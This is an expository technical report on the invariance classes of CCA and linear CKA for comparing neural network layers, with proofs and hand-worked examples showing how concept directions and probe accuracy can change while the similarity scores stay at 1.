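# The invariance classes of CCA and CKA, and the concept rotations they cannot detect

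## What do CCA and CKA measure, and what is a concept direction?

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare two layers as wholes. Each method gives a single score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match by that method's standard. The two layers can come from the same network, from different networks, or from two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training.

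Researchers use these scores to study, for example, whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar layers, or in what order a network's layers settle during training. CCA is a classical statistical method that Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) were the first to use to compare the layers of deep networks, in *SVCCA*. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for the same purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

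Other research is about single concepts, such as the truth of a statement. A concept direction is a vector in a layer's activation space that stands for one such concept. Whether we can learn anything about that vector from a score for whole layers depends on what the score and the vector are each computed from.

### The representation matrix

Take n inputs, run them all through a network, and write down the activations of one layer. The result is a table with one row per example and one column per activation coordinate. Then subtract from each column its own mean, so that the cloud of examples sits around the origin. The centred table is the representation matrix X, with n rows and p columns. (A language model produces activations at every token, or word fragment, so a researcher also has to choose a position to read from. The last token is a common choice.)

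A second layer gives a second matrix Y. It may have a different number of columns, but its n rows must come from the same inputs as the rows of X, in the same order, so row 12 of each matrix comes from the same input. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) describes the usual set-up this way, with the same inputs running through two networks, two layers or two attention heads. The rows must match because often nothing else links the two matrices. For example, column 7 of one network may have nothing in common with column 7 of another network trained separately.

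Each row of the table represents one example as a point in p-dimensional space, and each column lists one neuron's responses to the n examples. Raghu and colleagues treat a neuron as this vector of responses and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. CKA is easiest to understand by rows and CCA by columns. Both scores depend on the inputs used to build the table, so the same two layers could score differently on another data set.

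### Concept directions and probes

To find a direction for a concept, a researcher collects inputs that have the concept and inputs that lack it, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The concept direction is the vector θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the mean activation with the concept and μ⁻ is the mean without it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) computed such vectors from LLaMA-2 models' activations on true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]".

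The standard way to compare two directions u and v is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Some authors drop the sign. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, takes absolute values, arguing that the sign only reflects which group is labelled "positive", and notes that a 180° reversal then registers as no rotation. But if the labels stay the same from layer to layer, taking absolute values hides a real change, since a classifier built on the old direction would get its answers backwards after a reversal.

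Such a linear classifier is called a probe. It computes w·x + b for an activation vector x and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. A researcher who wants to use a probe on another layer or checkpoint can carry it over unchanged (a transferred probe) or train a new one there (a refitted probe). The two can have very different accuracies.

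The weight vector w often does not point along θ, because θ is the direction in which the groups differ, while w is chosen to separate them despite other variation in the activations. Marks and Tegmark describe the case in which another feature also varies, along a direction not perpendicular to the concept's. Logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, then tilts w away from the concept direction to reduce the interference. When new data come from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark make a similar correction to their difference-of-means probe by replacing θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the two groups.

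The tilt can be large. Suppose that the group means differ by θ = (1, 0), and that within each group the first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Then Σ⁻¹θ = (1, −1), which is 45° away from θ. Taking the dot product of the activations with either vector gives group means one unit apart, but the variance within a group is 2 with θ and 1 with (1, −1). The second coordinate has the same mean in both groups, but it shares some of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting it cancels part of that noise.

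In real models, a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the difference of means. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on two language models, across 25 reasoning tasks and three layers of each model. Each probe had to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into a run in which the model answers at once. The researchers also computed each probe's activation pattern, which undoes the tilt by multiplying the weights w by the covariance matrix of the activations. The pattern and the difference of means were almost the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which correspond to angles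 of more than 70°. The weights were also less stable. When the researchers trained each probe five times on different subsets of the questions, the two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 and 0.84 in the two models, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

When probes are refitted at each layer, their weights may differ even if the concept has not rotated, because the noise around it or the training sample may have changed. In this report, "concept direction" therefore means the difference of means, unless a study used something else.

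### Why directions in different layers are comparable at all

A cosine between vectors from two layers makes sense only if the layers use the same coordinates. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, they do. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the model as a series of layers that all work on one running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token, which is the vector the model looks up for that word fragment. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

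stream after layer ℓ = stream before layer ℓ + output of layer ℓ

The 7th coordinate after layer 3 and the 7th coordinate after layer 20 are thus the same running total at two points in the network. If no later layer added anything that depended on a concept, along its direction or any other, the concept's difference of means would not change.

Later layers do write to the stream, though, and what they write depends on what is already in it. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* warns against reading too much into the fact that layers write by addition. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at an early layer, the stream at a later layer will not differ by just v, or by any simple function of v, because every layer in between receives a different input and responds to it nonlinearly. The shared coordinates make it meaningful to ask whether a concept has kept its direction,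 but they don't determine whether it has.

Separately trained networks have no such common vector. If their layers differ in width, the cosine between their concept directions is not even defined.

### Linear CKA

Because the columns of X and Y don't correspond, Kornblith and colleagues first compared examples with each other within each layer. The dot products between all pairs of rows of X form the Gram matrix XXᵀ. Entry (i, j) is large and positive when examples i and j lie far from the origin in the same direction, and negative when they lie on opposite sides of it. The second layer has its own Gram matrix, YYᵀ. Both matrices are n-by-n, whatever the widths of the layers, and entry (i, j) refers to the same pair of examples in both.

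The natural way to compare two tables of equal size is to multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. For symmetric tables that sum equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of their matrix product, tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). A trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖ around a matrix is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The right-hand side involves columns only: each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one column of Y with one column of X, which for centred columns is their covariance up to a constant factor. Comparing the examples pair by pair and comparing the neurons pair by pair thus lead to the same number.

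This number grows with the scale of the activations, so linear CKA divides it by the sizes of the two tables:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Because ‖XᵀX‖ equals ‖XXᵀ‖, the formula is the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector of n² numbers. The cosine between two concept directions instead compares vectors of p numbers. The numerator is a sum of squares, so the score cannot be negative. The score is 0 when no column of X correlates with any column of Y, and 1 when one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

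In practice people compute the version with columns because its matrices are smaller. With 10,000 examples and layers of 512 neurons, YᵀX has about 262,000 entries, while each Gram matrix has 100 million. The "kernel" in the name refers to a more general form that replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity between examples. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a measure that emphasizes nearby examples, got similar results in most of their experiments, and made the linear form, which uses the dot product, their default.

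### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA works on the columns. Choose a set of weights a for the neurons of the first layer and a set b for those of the second. Then Xa and Yb are two lists of n numbers, one weighted sum per example, and they have an ordinary correlation. CCA finds the a and b that make this correlation as high as possible, which gives the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair under the condition that the new sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer, and so on until the narrower layer runs out of dimensions. If that layer has p neurons, there are p canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1, and the usual score is their mean:

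mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) describes how to compute the canonical correlations directly, without a search. The first step, called whitening, transforms each layer so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The second step computes the matrix of covariances between the whitened coordinates of one layer and those of the other. The singular values of this matrix (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes) are the canonical correlations.

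CCA also differs from CKA in that it whitens each layer, so a direction that held 40% of the layer's variance counts no more than one that held 0.1%. Kornblith and colleagues make this difference exact by writing both scores in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which a layer's examples vary, ordered by variance. The mean squared canonical correlation adds up the squared overlaps between every component of one layer and every component of the other, weighted equally. Linear CKA adds up the same squared overlaps but multiplies each by the variances of the two components involved. A few high-variance components can therefore dominate a CKA score, and a concept that accounts for little of the variance contributes little to it.

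Two variants of CCA lie in between. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), from Raghu and colleagues, keeps only the directions of highest variance, usually enough to explain 99% of the total, and runs CCA on those. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues, replaces the plain mean of the correlations with a weighted mean, in which a correlation counts for more if its weighted sum accounts for more of the first layer's original activations.

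### Four examples for calculation by hand

Real representation matrices are too big to check on paper, but four examples in two dimensions are enough to show most of what can happen to a concept. Let concept A set the sign of the first coordinate and concept B the sign of the second:

| Example | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | present | present |
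| 2 | +1 | −1 | present | absent |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | absent | present |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | absent | absent |

The two columns of numbers form the matrix X. Each column already has mean zero, and the two are uncorrelated. The mean activation with concept A is (1, 0) and the mean without it is (−1, 0), so the direction of A is (2, 0). Likewise, the direction of B is (0, 2), and the cosine between the two directions is 0. In the Gram matrix, every example has a dot product of 2 with itself, −2 with the example in the opposite corner of the square, and 0 with the other two.

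When a second layer receives these four examples, CKA and CCA measure whether the examples keep the same arrangement, such as the corners of a square with 1 opposite 4 and 2 opposite 3. What counts as the same arrangement differs between the two measures. Checking whether concept A still lies along (2, 0) requires computing its direction again in the new layer and taking the cosine between the two directions.

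Recent work on language models reports the two separately. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), a study of emotion vectors in open models, uses CKA to compare the whole set of emotions between layers and the cosine to check whether the axis from negative to positive emotion keeps its direction. It computes CKA on one vector per emotion, not one row per input. The two results can differ even between neighbouring layers. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts in four models, a concept's vectors at adjacent layers have a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, while the tables of similarities among all the concepts correlate at 0.98 to 0.99 between layers.

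## Which changes to a layer leave each score exactly the same?

The invariance class of a score is the set of changes to a layer that never affect it. Linear CKA and CCA have different invariance classes. Rotating the square of four examples by 30° leaves both scores at 1. Stretching the square into a rectangle twice as long as it is wide leaves CCA at 1 but lowers linear CKA to 0.86.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call a score s invariant to a set of maps if s(X, Y) = s(φ(X), ψ(Y)) for all layers X and Y and any two maps φ and ψ from the set, so each layer may change independently of the other. Changing a layer by a map from the set therefore leaves its score with any other layer the same. In particular, comparing a layer with a copy changed by such a map gives the same score as comparing the layer with itself, which is 1 for both CCA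 and linear CKA.

### From permutations to invertible linear maps

Five kinds of change matter here. Each applies the same map to every row of X, that is, to every example.

| Change | New matrix | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | XP, where P reorders the columns | Lengths, angles and each neuron's list of responses |
| Orthogonal transformation | XQ, where QᵀQ = I | Lengths and angles |
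| Isotropic scaling | cX, with c > 0 | Angles and ratios of lengths |
| Invertible linear map | XA, where A has an inverse | The set of lists that weighted sums of the neurons can produce |
| Shift | X with the same vector added to each row | Distances between examples |

Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear map. Isotropic scaling is also an invertible linear map, but it is orthogonal only when c = 1. A shift is not linear, but subtracting the column means removes it, so both scores are invariant to it.

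*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) requires each set of maps to be a group. The set must contain the map that changes nothing, the inverse of each of its maps, and the composition of any two of them. "Equal up to a rotation" then sorts all layers into families that do not overlap, as congruence does for triangles.

These families can include changes that most people wouldn't call rotations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a convolutional layer, which has activations for every position in an image. If a researcher flattens each image's activations into one row, shuffling the positions in the same way for every image only permutes the columns. The CKA between a layer with coherent spatial patterns and a scrambled copy of it is therefore 1.

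### Why the classes differ

For linear CKA the proof takes one line. Let Y = cXQ. Then

YYᵀ = c²XQQᵀXᵀ = c²XXᵀ

because QQᵀ = I. The Gram matrix changes only by the factor c², and a cosine between two flattened Gram matrices does not depend on such a factor. Permutations need no separate proof, since, as *Geometric Stability* (2026) notes, permutation matrices are orthogonal.

With a general invertible matrix A, the Gram matrix becomes XAAᵀXᵀ, and the product AAᵀ does not cancel. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, point out that it reweights the layer's principal components, which in general changes the score. If we stretch the first coordinate of the square by a factor k, the CKA between the old layer and the new one is

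CKA = (k² + 1) / √(2k⁴ + 2)

This is 0.86 for k = 2 and approaches 0.71 as k grows.

Statisticians knew about this invariance long before anyone applied CKA to neural networks. Linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which Escoufier introduced in the 1970s. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) lists rotation, overall scaling and shifts as changes that leave the coefficient at 1. It also notes that for two tables of one column each, the RV coefficient is the square of the ordinary correlation. A correlation of −1 therefore also gives a score of 1, which is the simplest case of a reflection that the score does not detect.

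For CCA, let Y = XA, with A invertible. Every weighted sum of Y's columns is also a weighted sum of X's columns, since Yb = X(Ab), and the reverse is true because Xa = Y(A⁻¹a). The two layers therefore have the same column space, the set of all lists of n numbers that weighted sums of their columns can produce. CCA searches this space for the best correlations with a third layer, so it finds the same canonical correlations for X and Y. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly describes CCA as a measure of how well two linear subspaces align.

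### Why there is no class in between

Allowing each coordinate its own scale looks like a modest addition to the rotations. Kornblith and colleagues point out that it already brings in every invertible linear map. The singular value decomposition writes any invertible matrix as

A = UDVᵀ

where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal with positive entries. Applying A thus amounts to a rotation, a separate rescaling of each coordinate, and another rotation. If none of these steps affects a score, A does not affect it either. Even the shear that sends (x, y) to (x, x + y) is a rotation, a stretch by 1.62 along one axis with a squeeze by 0.62 along the other, and a second rotation.

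*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses the same decomposition to prove that its scores are not invariant to all invertible maps. The scores depend only on the order of similarities between examples, and they are invariant to orthogonal transformations. The proof therefore needs only one uneven scaling that changes the order.

No invariance class lies strictly between that of linear CKA and that of CCA, because adding one uneven scaling to linear CKA's class produces all of CCA's. Suppose a score is invariant to all orthogonal transformations, to isotropic scaling, and to one fixed scaling D that stretches coordinate 1 more than coordinate 2. Applying D, swapping the two coordinates, applying the inverse of D, and swapping them back stretches coordinate 1 by some factor r and shrinks coordinate 2 by the same factor. If this is done twice with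 a rotation in between, the combined stretch is r² for a rotation of 0°, 1 for 90°, and every value in between for the angles between them. Repeating the procedure gives any factor for any pair of coordinates, and together with isotropic scaling this produces every possible D.

Williams and colleagues define a family of distances in which a setting α controls how far the method whitens each layer before rotating one onto the other. With full whitening (α = 0), the distance is invariant to all invertible linear maps. With no whitening (α = 1), it is invariant to rotations and isotropic scaling. Intermediate settings are less sensitive to uneven stretching than α = 1, but they are not exactly invariant to it or, according to Klabunde and colleagues, to isotropic scaling.

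Kornblith and colleagues show that if a score is invariant to orthogonal maps, computing it on whitened layers makes it invariant to all invertible maps. For two layers of equal width, linear CKA after whitening equals the mean squared canonical correlation from CCA.

### What a score of 1 proves

A change from the class keeps the score at 1. Conversely, if the score stays at 1, the change is from the class, though for CCA this holds only under one condition.

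A linear CKA of 1 requires proportional Gram matrices, so YYᵀ = c²XXᵀ for some positive c. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and *The duality diagram in data analysis* (2012) states the same condition for the RV coefficient.

It follows that Y = cXQ. Assume first that the layers have the same width. Let a be any vector of weights, and use it to sum the rows of cX and the rows of Y. The squared lengths of the two sums, c²aᵀXXᵀa and aᵀYYᵀa, are equal. So we can send each row of cX to the matching row of Y and extend this map to all weighted sums of rows without contradiction or any change in length. The result is a rotation from the space that X's examples span to the space that Y's examples span. We can complete Q with any rotation between the directions that no example uses. If one layer is narrower than the other, we can add columns of zeros to it, which changes no dot product.

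*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) reaches the same conclusion differently, by proving that the distance remaining between two layers after the best possible rotation equals the Bures distance, which depends only on their Gram matrices. If the Gram matrices are equal, the remaining distance is zero.

The factor c stays unknown. For this reason, *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) warns that the RV coefficient cannot distinguish a perfect reconstruction from one with the right structure at the wrong scale.

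For CCA, the condition is that X and Y have the same rank r. Suppose that all r canonical correlations are 1. Two centred lists with a correlation of 1 are positive multiples of each other, so each weighted sum Xaᵢ is a multiple of its partner Ybᵢ. The r sums from X are uncorrelated, so they are linearly independent and span X's r-dimensional column space. The same holds for Y, so the two column spaces are identical. If neither layer has redundant columns, Y = XA for some invertible A.

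If two layers differ in rank, a mean CCA of 1 shows only that the smaller column space lies inside the larger one. For example, a one-neuron layer containing only the first column of the square has a mean CCA of 1 with the complete square, even though it lacks the second coordinate. Their linear CKA is 0.71.

A score of 1 therefore shows that two layers are equal up to some map in the class, but not which one. For example, a linear CKA of 1 proves that some Q exists, but Q may leave every direction in place or turn all of them by 90°.

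### The other indexes and their exceptions

Kornblith and colleagues tabulated the invariances of all the indexes in their experiments:

| Index | Invertible linear maps | Orthogonal transformations | Isotropic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (share of X's variance that Y predicts) | Y only | Yes | Yes |
| CCA (mean or mean squared correlation) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | If it keeps the same subspace | Yes | Yes |
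| PWCCA | No | No | Yes |
| Linear HSIC (the numerator of linear CKA, up to a constant) | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes |
| RBF CKA | No | Yes | Depends on the bandwidth |

SVCCA needs its condition because uneven rescaling can change which directions it keeps before running CCA. For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1,000 and 1. The first holds 99.9% of the variance, so SVCCA with a 99% threshold keeps only that one. Dividing the first coordinate by 1,000 reduces its variance to 0.001, and SVCCA then keeps only the second. CCA between the old and new layers is 1, but SVCCA is 0 because the two coordinates it kept are uncorrelated. The effect can be much smaller in practice. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports SVCCA scores of 0.97 to 0.99 between a network's features and copies in which each coordinate had its own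 scale.

PWCCA is harder to understand, because it is a weighted mean of canonical correlations, and an invertible map does not change those. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* even lists it as invariant to any such map. But the weights can change. The weight of the i-th correlation is

αᵢ = |hᵢ·x₁| + |hᵢ·x₂| + … + |hᵢ·xₚ|

where hᵢ is the weighted sum Xaᵢ, scaled to length 1, and x₁ to xₚ are the columns of X. Suppose that x₁ = h₁ + h₂ and x₂ = h₂, and that the canonical correlations with another layer are 1 and 0. The weights are 1 and 2, so PWCCA is 1/3. Rotate X by 45°, and its columns become (h₁ + 2h₂)/√2 and −h₁/√2. Both weights are now √2, and PWCCA is 1/2.

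*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* compares a layer with a rescaled copy of itself. All the correlations are then 1, so the weights make no difference and PWCCA stays at 1. This invariance does not extend to comparisons with other layers. Rotation can change PWCCA because its weights use the absolute values of dot products. If the dot products were squared instead, each weight would be a squared length, which no rotation changes. Kornblith and colleagues show that if the correlations are squared as well, PWCCA becomes the linear regression index. Klabunde and colleagues mark PWCCA as sensitive even to permutations, but this does not follow from the formula, since reordering the columns only reorders the terms of a sum.

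RBF CKA replaces the dot product between two examples with exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Rotations preserve distances, so they don't change the score. Scaling can change it if σ is fixed. With σ = 1, two examples at a distance of 2 have a similarity of 0.14, and doubling the layer's scale reduces this to 0.0003. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, so σ scales with the layer and the score stays the same.

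### When a layer has more neurons than there are examples

Invariance to all invertible linear maps has a drawback for wide layers. Kornblith and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if two layers each have at least as many neurons as there are examples, n, and both matrices have full rank n, any index with this invariance gives the two layers the same score against every third layer.

If X and Y are full-rank layers with n rows and p columns, and p ≥ n, then an invertible linear map turns X into Y. The proof constructs this map by first adding p − n independent rows to X, all perpendicular to the existing ones, which makes a square, invertible matrix X′. Extending Y in the same way gives Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.

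Subtracting the column means makes the rows add up to zero, so the rank can be at most n − 1. For centred matrices, the theorem therefore applies at rank n − 1, and a width of n − 1 is enough to reach it. With 1,000 examples, a layer of 4,096 neurons that reaches rank 999 has a CCA score of 1 with a table of random numbers of the same size.

More examples help only gradually. With 6,000 examples, two layers of 4,096 independent neurons each span 4,096 of the 5,999 available dimensions. They must share at least 2 × 4,096 − 5,999 = 2,193 dimensions, so at least that many canonical correlations are exactly 1. The mean CCA is therefore at least 0.53, even if the layers are unrelated. In experiments with convolutional networks, Williams and colleagues also found that distances with a larger invariance class needed more examples to reach a stable value.

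Theorem 1 does not apply to linear CKA, because two wide layers can have quite different Gram matrices. Unrelated layers can still get a score well above 0, though. Josse and Holmes give the average RV coefficient when the rows of one table are shuffled at random:

√(βₓβᵧ) / (n − 1)

Here β measures how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. It is the square of the sum of the principal components' variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. For 1,000 examples and two layers that each use 100 dimensions equally, the average is 0.10.

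### How much freedom each class allows

An orthogonal matrix of size d has d² entries, but the condition QᵀQ = I imposes d(d + 1)/2 equations, leaving d(d − 1)/2 free parameters. At d = 4,096, the width of LLaMA 3.1 8B's residual stream, that is 8,386,560 parameters, and isotropic scaling adds one more. An invertible matrix of the same size has d² = 16,777,216 free parameters, because almost every square matrix has an inverse. Permutations have no continuous parameters, but there are 4,096! of them, a number with about 13,000 digits.

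How these numbers compare with the size of the data depends on the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a representation matrix of this width holds about 41 million numbers. A rotation has a fifth as many free parameters, and an invertible map has two fifths as many.

With 1,000 examples, a centred matrix has about 4.1 million free numbers, but linear CKA depends only on its Gram matrix, which has 499,500. About 88% of the degrees of freedom in the examples' positions in activation space therefore have no effect on linear CKA. By Theorem 1, none of them affect CCA. A single direction has only 4,095 parameters, and a rotation can turn it into any other direction in the space.

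## What can happen to a concept while the score stays at 1?

When linear CKA is 1, one layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. When CCA is 1 and the layers have the same rank, some invertible linear map turns one into the other. In both cases, a concept's direction can end up pointing anywhere in the space. The square of four examples is small enough to show this by hand.

On the square, the probe for concept A has weights (1, 0) and offset 0, so it predicts that A is present whenever the first coordinate is positive. For each of six changes to the layer, the table lists the cosine between A's old and new directions and the accuracy of the transferred probe for A.

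| Change | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Cosine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the coordinates | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Reverse every sign (Y = −X) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| Rotate by 30° | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Rotate by 60° | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Tilt B towards A until their cosine is 0.9 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Give A length 3 and B length 1, then exchange directions and lengths | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

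### Swaps, reversals and rotations

Swapping the coordinates sends example 2 from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) and example 3 the other way, while examples 1 and 4 stay where they are. The swap leaves every dot product between examples unchanged, so both scores are 1. But the mean activation is now (0, 1) with A and (0, −1) without it, so A's direction has turned from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The transferred probe still uses the first coordinate, which now depends only on concept B, so it predicts B perfectly. As a probe for A, it is right about examples 1 and 4, where A and B are both present or both absent, and wrong about the other two.

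The cosine of 0 and the accuracy of 50% depend on A and B being uncorrelated. If B is present in three quarters of the examples with A and in one quarter of those without it, the difference of means for A includes part of B's contribution and points along (2, 1). After the swap it points along (1, 2), so the cosine is 0.8. The transferred probe is right 75% of the time, although it uses only B's coordinate. A reader who saw only these two numbers might conclude that A had moved a little, even though it had swapped places with B.

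Reversing every sign moves each example to the opposite corner, so the transferred probe misclassifies all four. Flipping its answers corrects them, which would not have worked after the swap.

A rotation by θ gives example 1 a first coordinate of cos θ − sin θ and example 2 a first coordinate of cos θ + sin θ. Example 4 has the negative of example 1's value, and example 3 has the negative of example 2's. The probe therefore classifies all four examples correctly while θ is below 45°. Between 45° and 135°, it misclassifies examples 1 and 4, so accuracy is 50%. Beyond 135°, it misclassifies all four, and accuracy is 0%. The cosine changes gradually, from 0.72 at 44° to 0.69 at 46°.

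Accuracy jumps because the examples sit at just four points. Suppose instead that the examples with A form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, centred at a distance m from the origin, and that the examples without A form the same cloud on the opposite side. The accuracy of the transferred probe is then

accuracy = Φ((m/σ) cos θ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With m = 2σ, accuracy is 98% before the rotation, 92% at 45°, 84% at 60° and 50% at 90°. A transferred probe can thus stay fairly accurate even though the concept has turned a long way.

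The network's own next layer has the same problem as a transferred probe if its weights don't change. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out that rotating the activations alone preserves their Gram matrix, and therefore CKA, but not the network's output.

### Tilts and unequal swaps

CCA also ignores the angles between concepts. To see this, write each example as a·v_A + b·v_B, where a is +1 if A is present and −1 if it is absent, and b does the same for B. On the square, v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1). Now turn v_B towards v_A, without changing its length, until the cosine between them is c. An example's row becomes

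(a + cb, b√(1 − c²))

As long as c is below 1, we can work out a and b from this row, so the map is invertible and the mean CCA is 1. At c = 0.999, the two concepts are only 2.6° apart, and the mean CCA is still 1.

Linear CKA does change, because the tilt squashes the square into a rhombus. Examples 1 and 4 move apart, and examples 2 and 3 move closer together. Putting the new rows into the formula gives

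CKA = 1/√(1 + c²)

which is 0.74 at c = 0.9 and never falls below 0.71.

The tilt doesn't change A's direction, but it affects A's probe more than B's. At c = 0.9, the first coordinates of the four examples are 1.9, 0.1, −0.1 and −1.9. The transferred probe for A still classifies all four correctly, but two are very close to its boundary. Concept B has turned by 64°, but its transferred probe, with weights (0, 1), gives 0.44 or −0.44 for every example because v_A's second coordinate is zero.

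For the unequal swap, let A have length 3 and B length 1, so that an example's row is (3a, b) and the examples form a rectangle. After A and B exchange both directions and lengths, the row is (3b, a). CCA, the cosine and the accuracy are the same as for the ordinary swap, but linear CKA drops to 0.22. As Kornblith and colleagues showed, CKA weights each overlap between principal components by the variances of the two components. The list of a values had a variance of 9 in the old layer and has 1 in the new one, and for the b values it is the reverse:

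CKA = (9·1 + 1·9) / (9² + 1²) = 18/82 = 0.22

CKA drops because the two concepts exchange lengths. If A turns to the second coordinate and keeps its length of 3, while B turns to the first and keeps its length of 1, the row is (b, 3a). This only swaps the coordinates, so CKA is 1. If the concepts instead exchange lengths and keep their directions, the row is (a, 3b) and CKA is again 0.22, even though the transferred probe for A is right every time.

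If A is m times as long as B, exchanging their lengths gives a CKA of 2m²/(m⁴ + 1). This is 0.47 for m = 2 and tends to 0 as m grows, but it is 0.98 for m = 1.1, so swapping concepts of nearly equal length hardly lowers the score. CCA does not depend on length. In a numerical check, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* found a mean canonical correlation of 1, up to rounding error, even when the smallest scale factor was 0.00003.

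### Which reassignments leave the scores at 1

The same reasoning works for any number of concepts. Let Z be a table with one row per example and one column per concept, holding the centred values of the concepts, and let the columns of V be their directions. Then

X = ZVᵀ

We treat anything else that varies in the layer as another concept. We then reassign the directions so that each concept either keeps its own direction and length or takes another concept's. If P is the permutation matrix for this reassignment, the new layer is Y = ZPVᵀ.

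If the concept directions are linearly independent, CCA stays at 1 however we reassign the concepts among them. A linear map can send each member of a linearly independent set anywhere, so some linear map sends every direction to its new one. This map can be invertible, because it only rearranges the directions and can leave the other vectors in a basis unchanged. The lengths of the directions and the angles between them don't matter. The concepts could even move to entirely new directions, as long as these were also linearly independent.

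For linear CKA, let G = VᵀV. This matrix holds the dot products between all pairs of directions, with the squared lengths on its diagonal. The two layers' Gram matrices are

XXᵀ = ZGZᵀ and YYᵀ = ZPGPᵀZᵀ

If PGPᵀ = G, then ZPGPᵀZᵀ = ZGZᵀ and CKA is 1. Conversely, if CKA is 1, then ZPGPᵀZᵀ = c²ZGZᵀ for some c. If Z has full column rank, meaning no concept's column is a weighted sum of the others, we can cancel Z on both sides to get PGPᵀ = c²G. Reordering the concepts does not change the sum of the diagonal, so c² = 1 and PGPᵀ = G.

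A reassignment leaves CKA at 1 if it preserves the length of every concept's direction and the dot product of every pair. When Z has full column rank, these are the only reassignments that do. For example, if ten concepts have perpendicular directions of equal length, all 3,628,800 ways of assigning them give a CKA of 1, but if the lengths all differ, only the original assignment does.

If there are only two concepts and their directions have equal length, they can always be swapped without lowering the score, whatever the angle between them. The reflection that swaps v₁ and v₂ fixes only the directions perpendicular to v₁ − v₂, so it leaves a third concept in place only if that concept has the same dot product with v₁ as with v₂. Suppose that three directions of length 1 have cosines of 0.5 between concepts 1 and 2, 0.2 between 1 and 3, and 0 between 2 and 3. Swapping concepts 1 and 2 then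 changes G, and CKA falls slightly below 1, to 0.98 if the concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

This value comes from a formula that Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive for large samples:

CKA = tr(GG′) / (‖G‖ ‖G′‖)

where G′ is the table of dot products between the new directions. On the four examples it is exact, because the values of A and B are uncorrelated and have the same variance. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, real features occur together, which their analysis does not capture. The rule for a score of exactly 1 does not need uncorrelated concepts, only a Z of full column rank.

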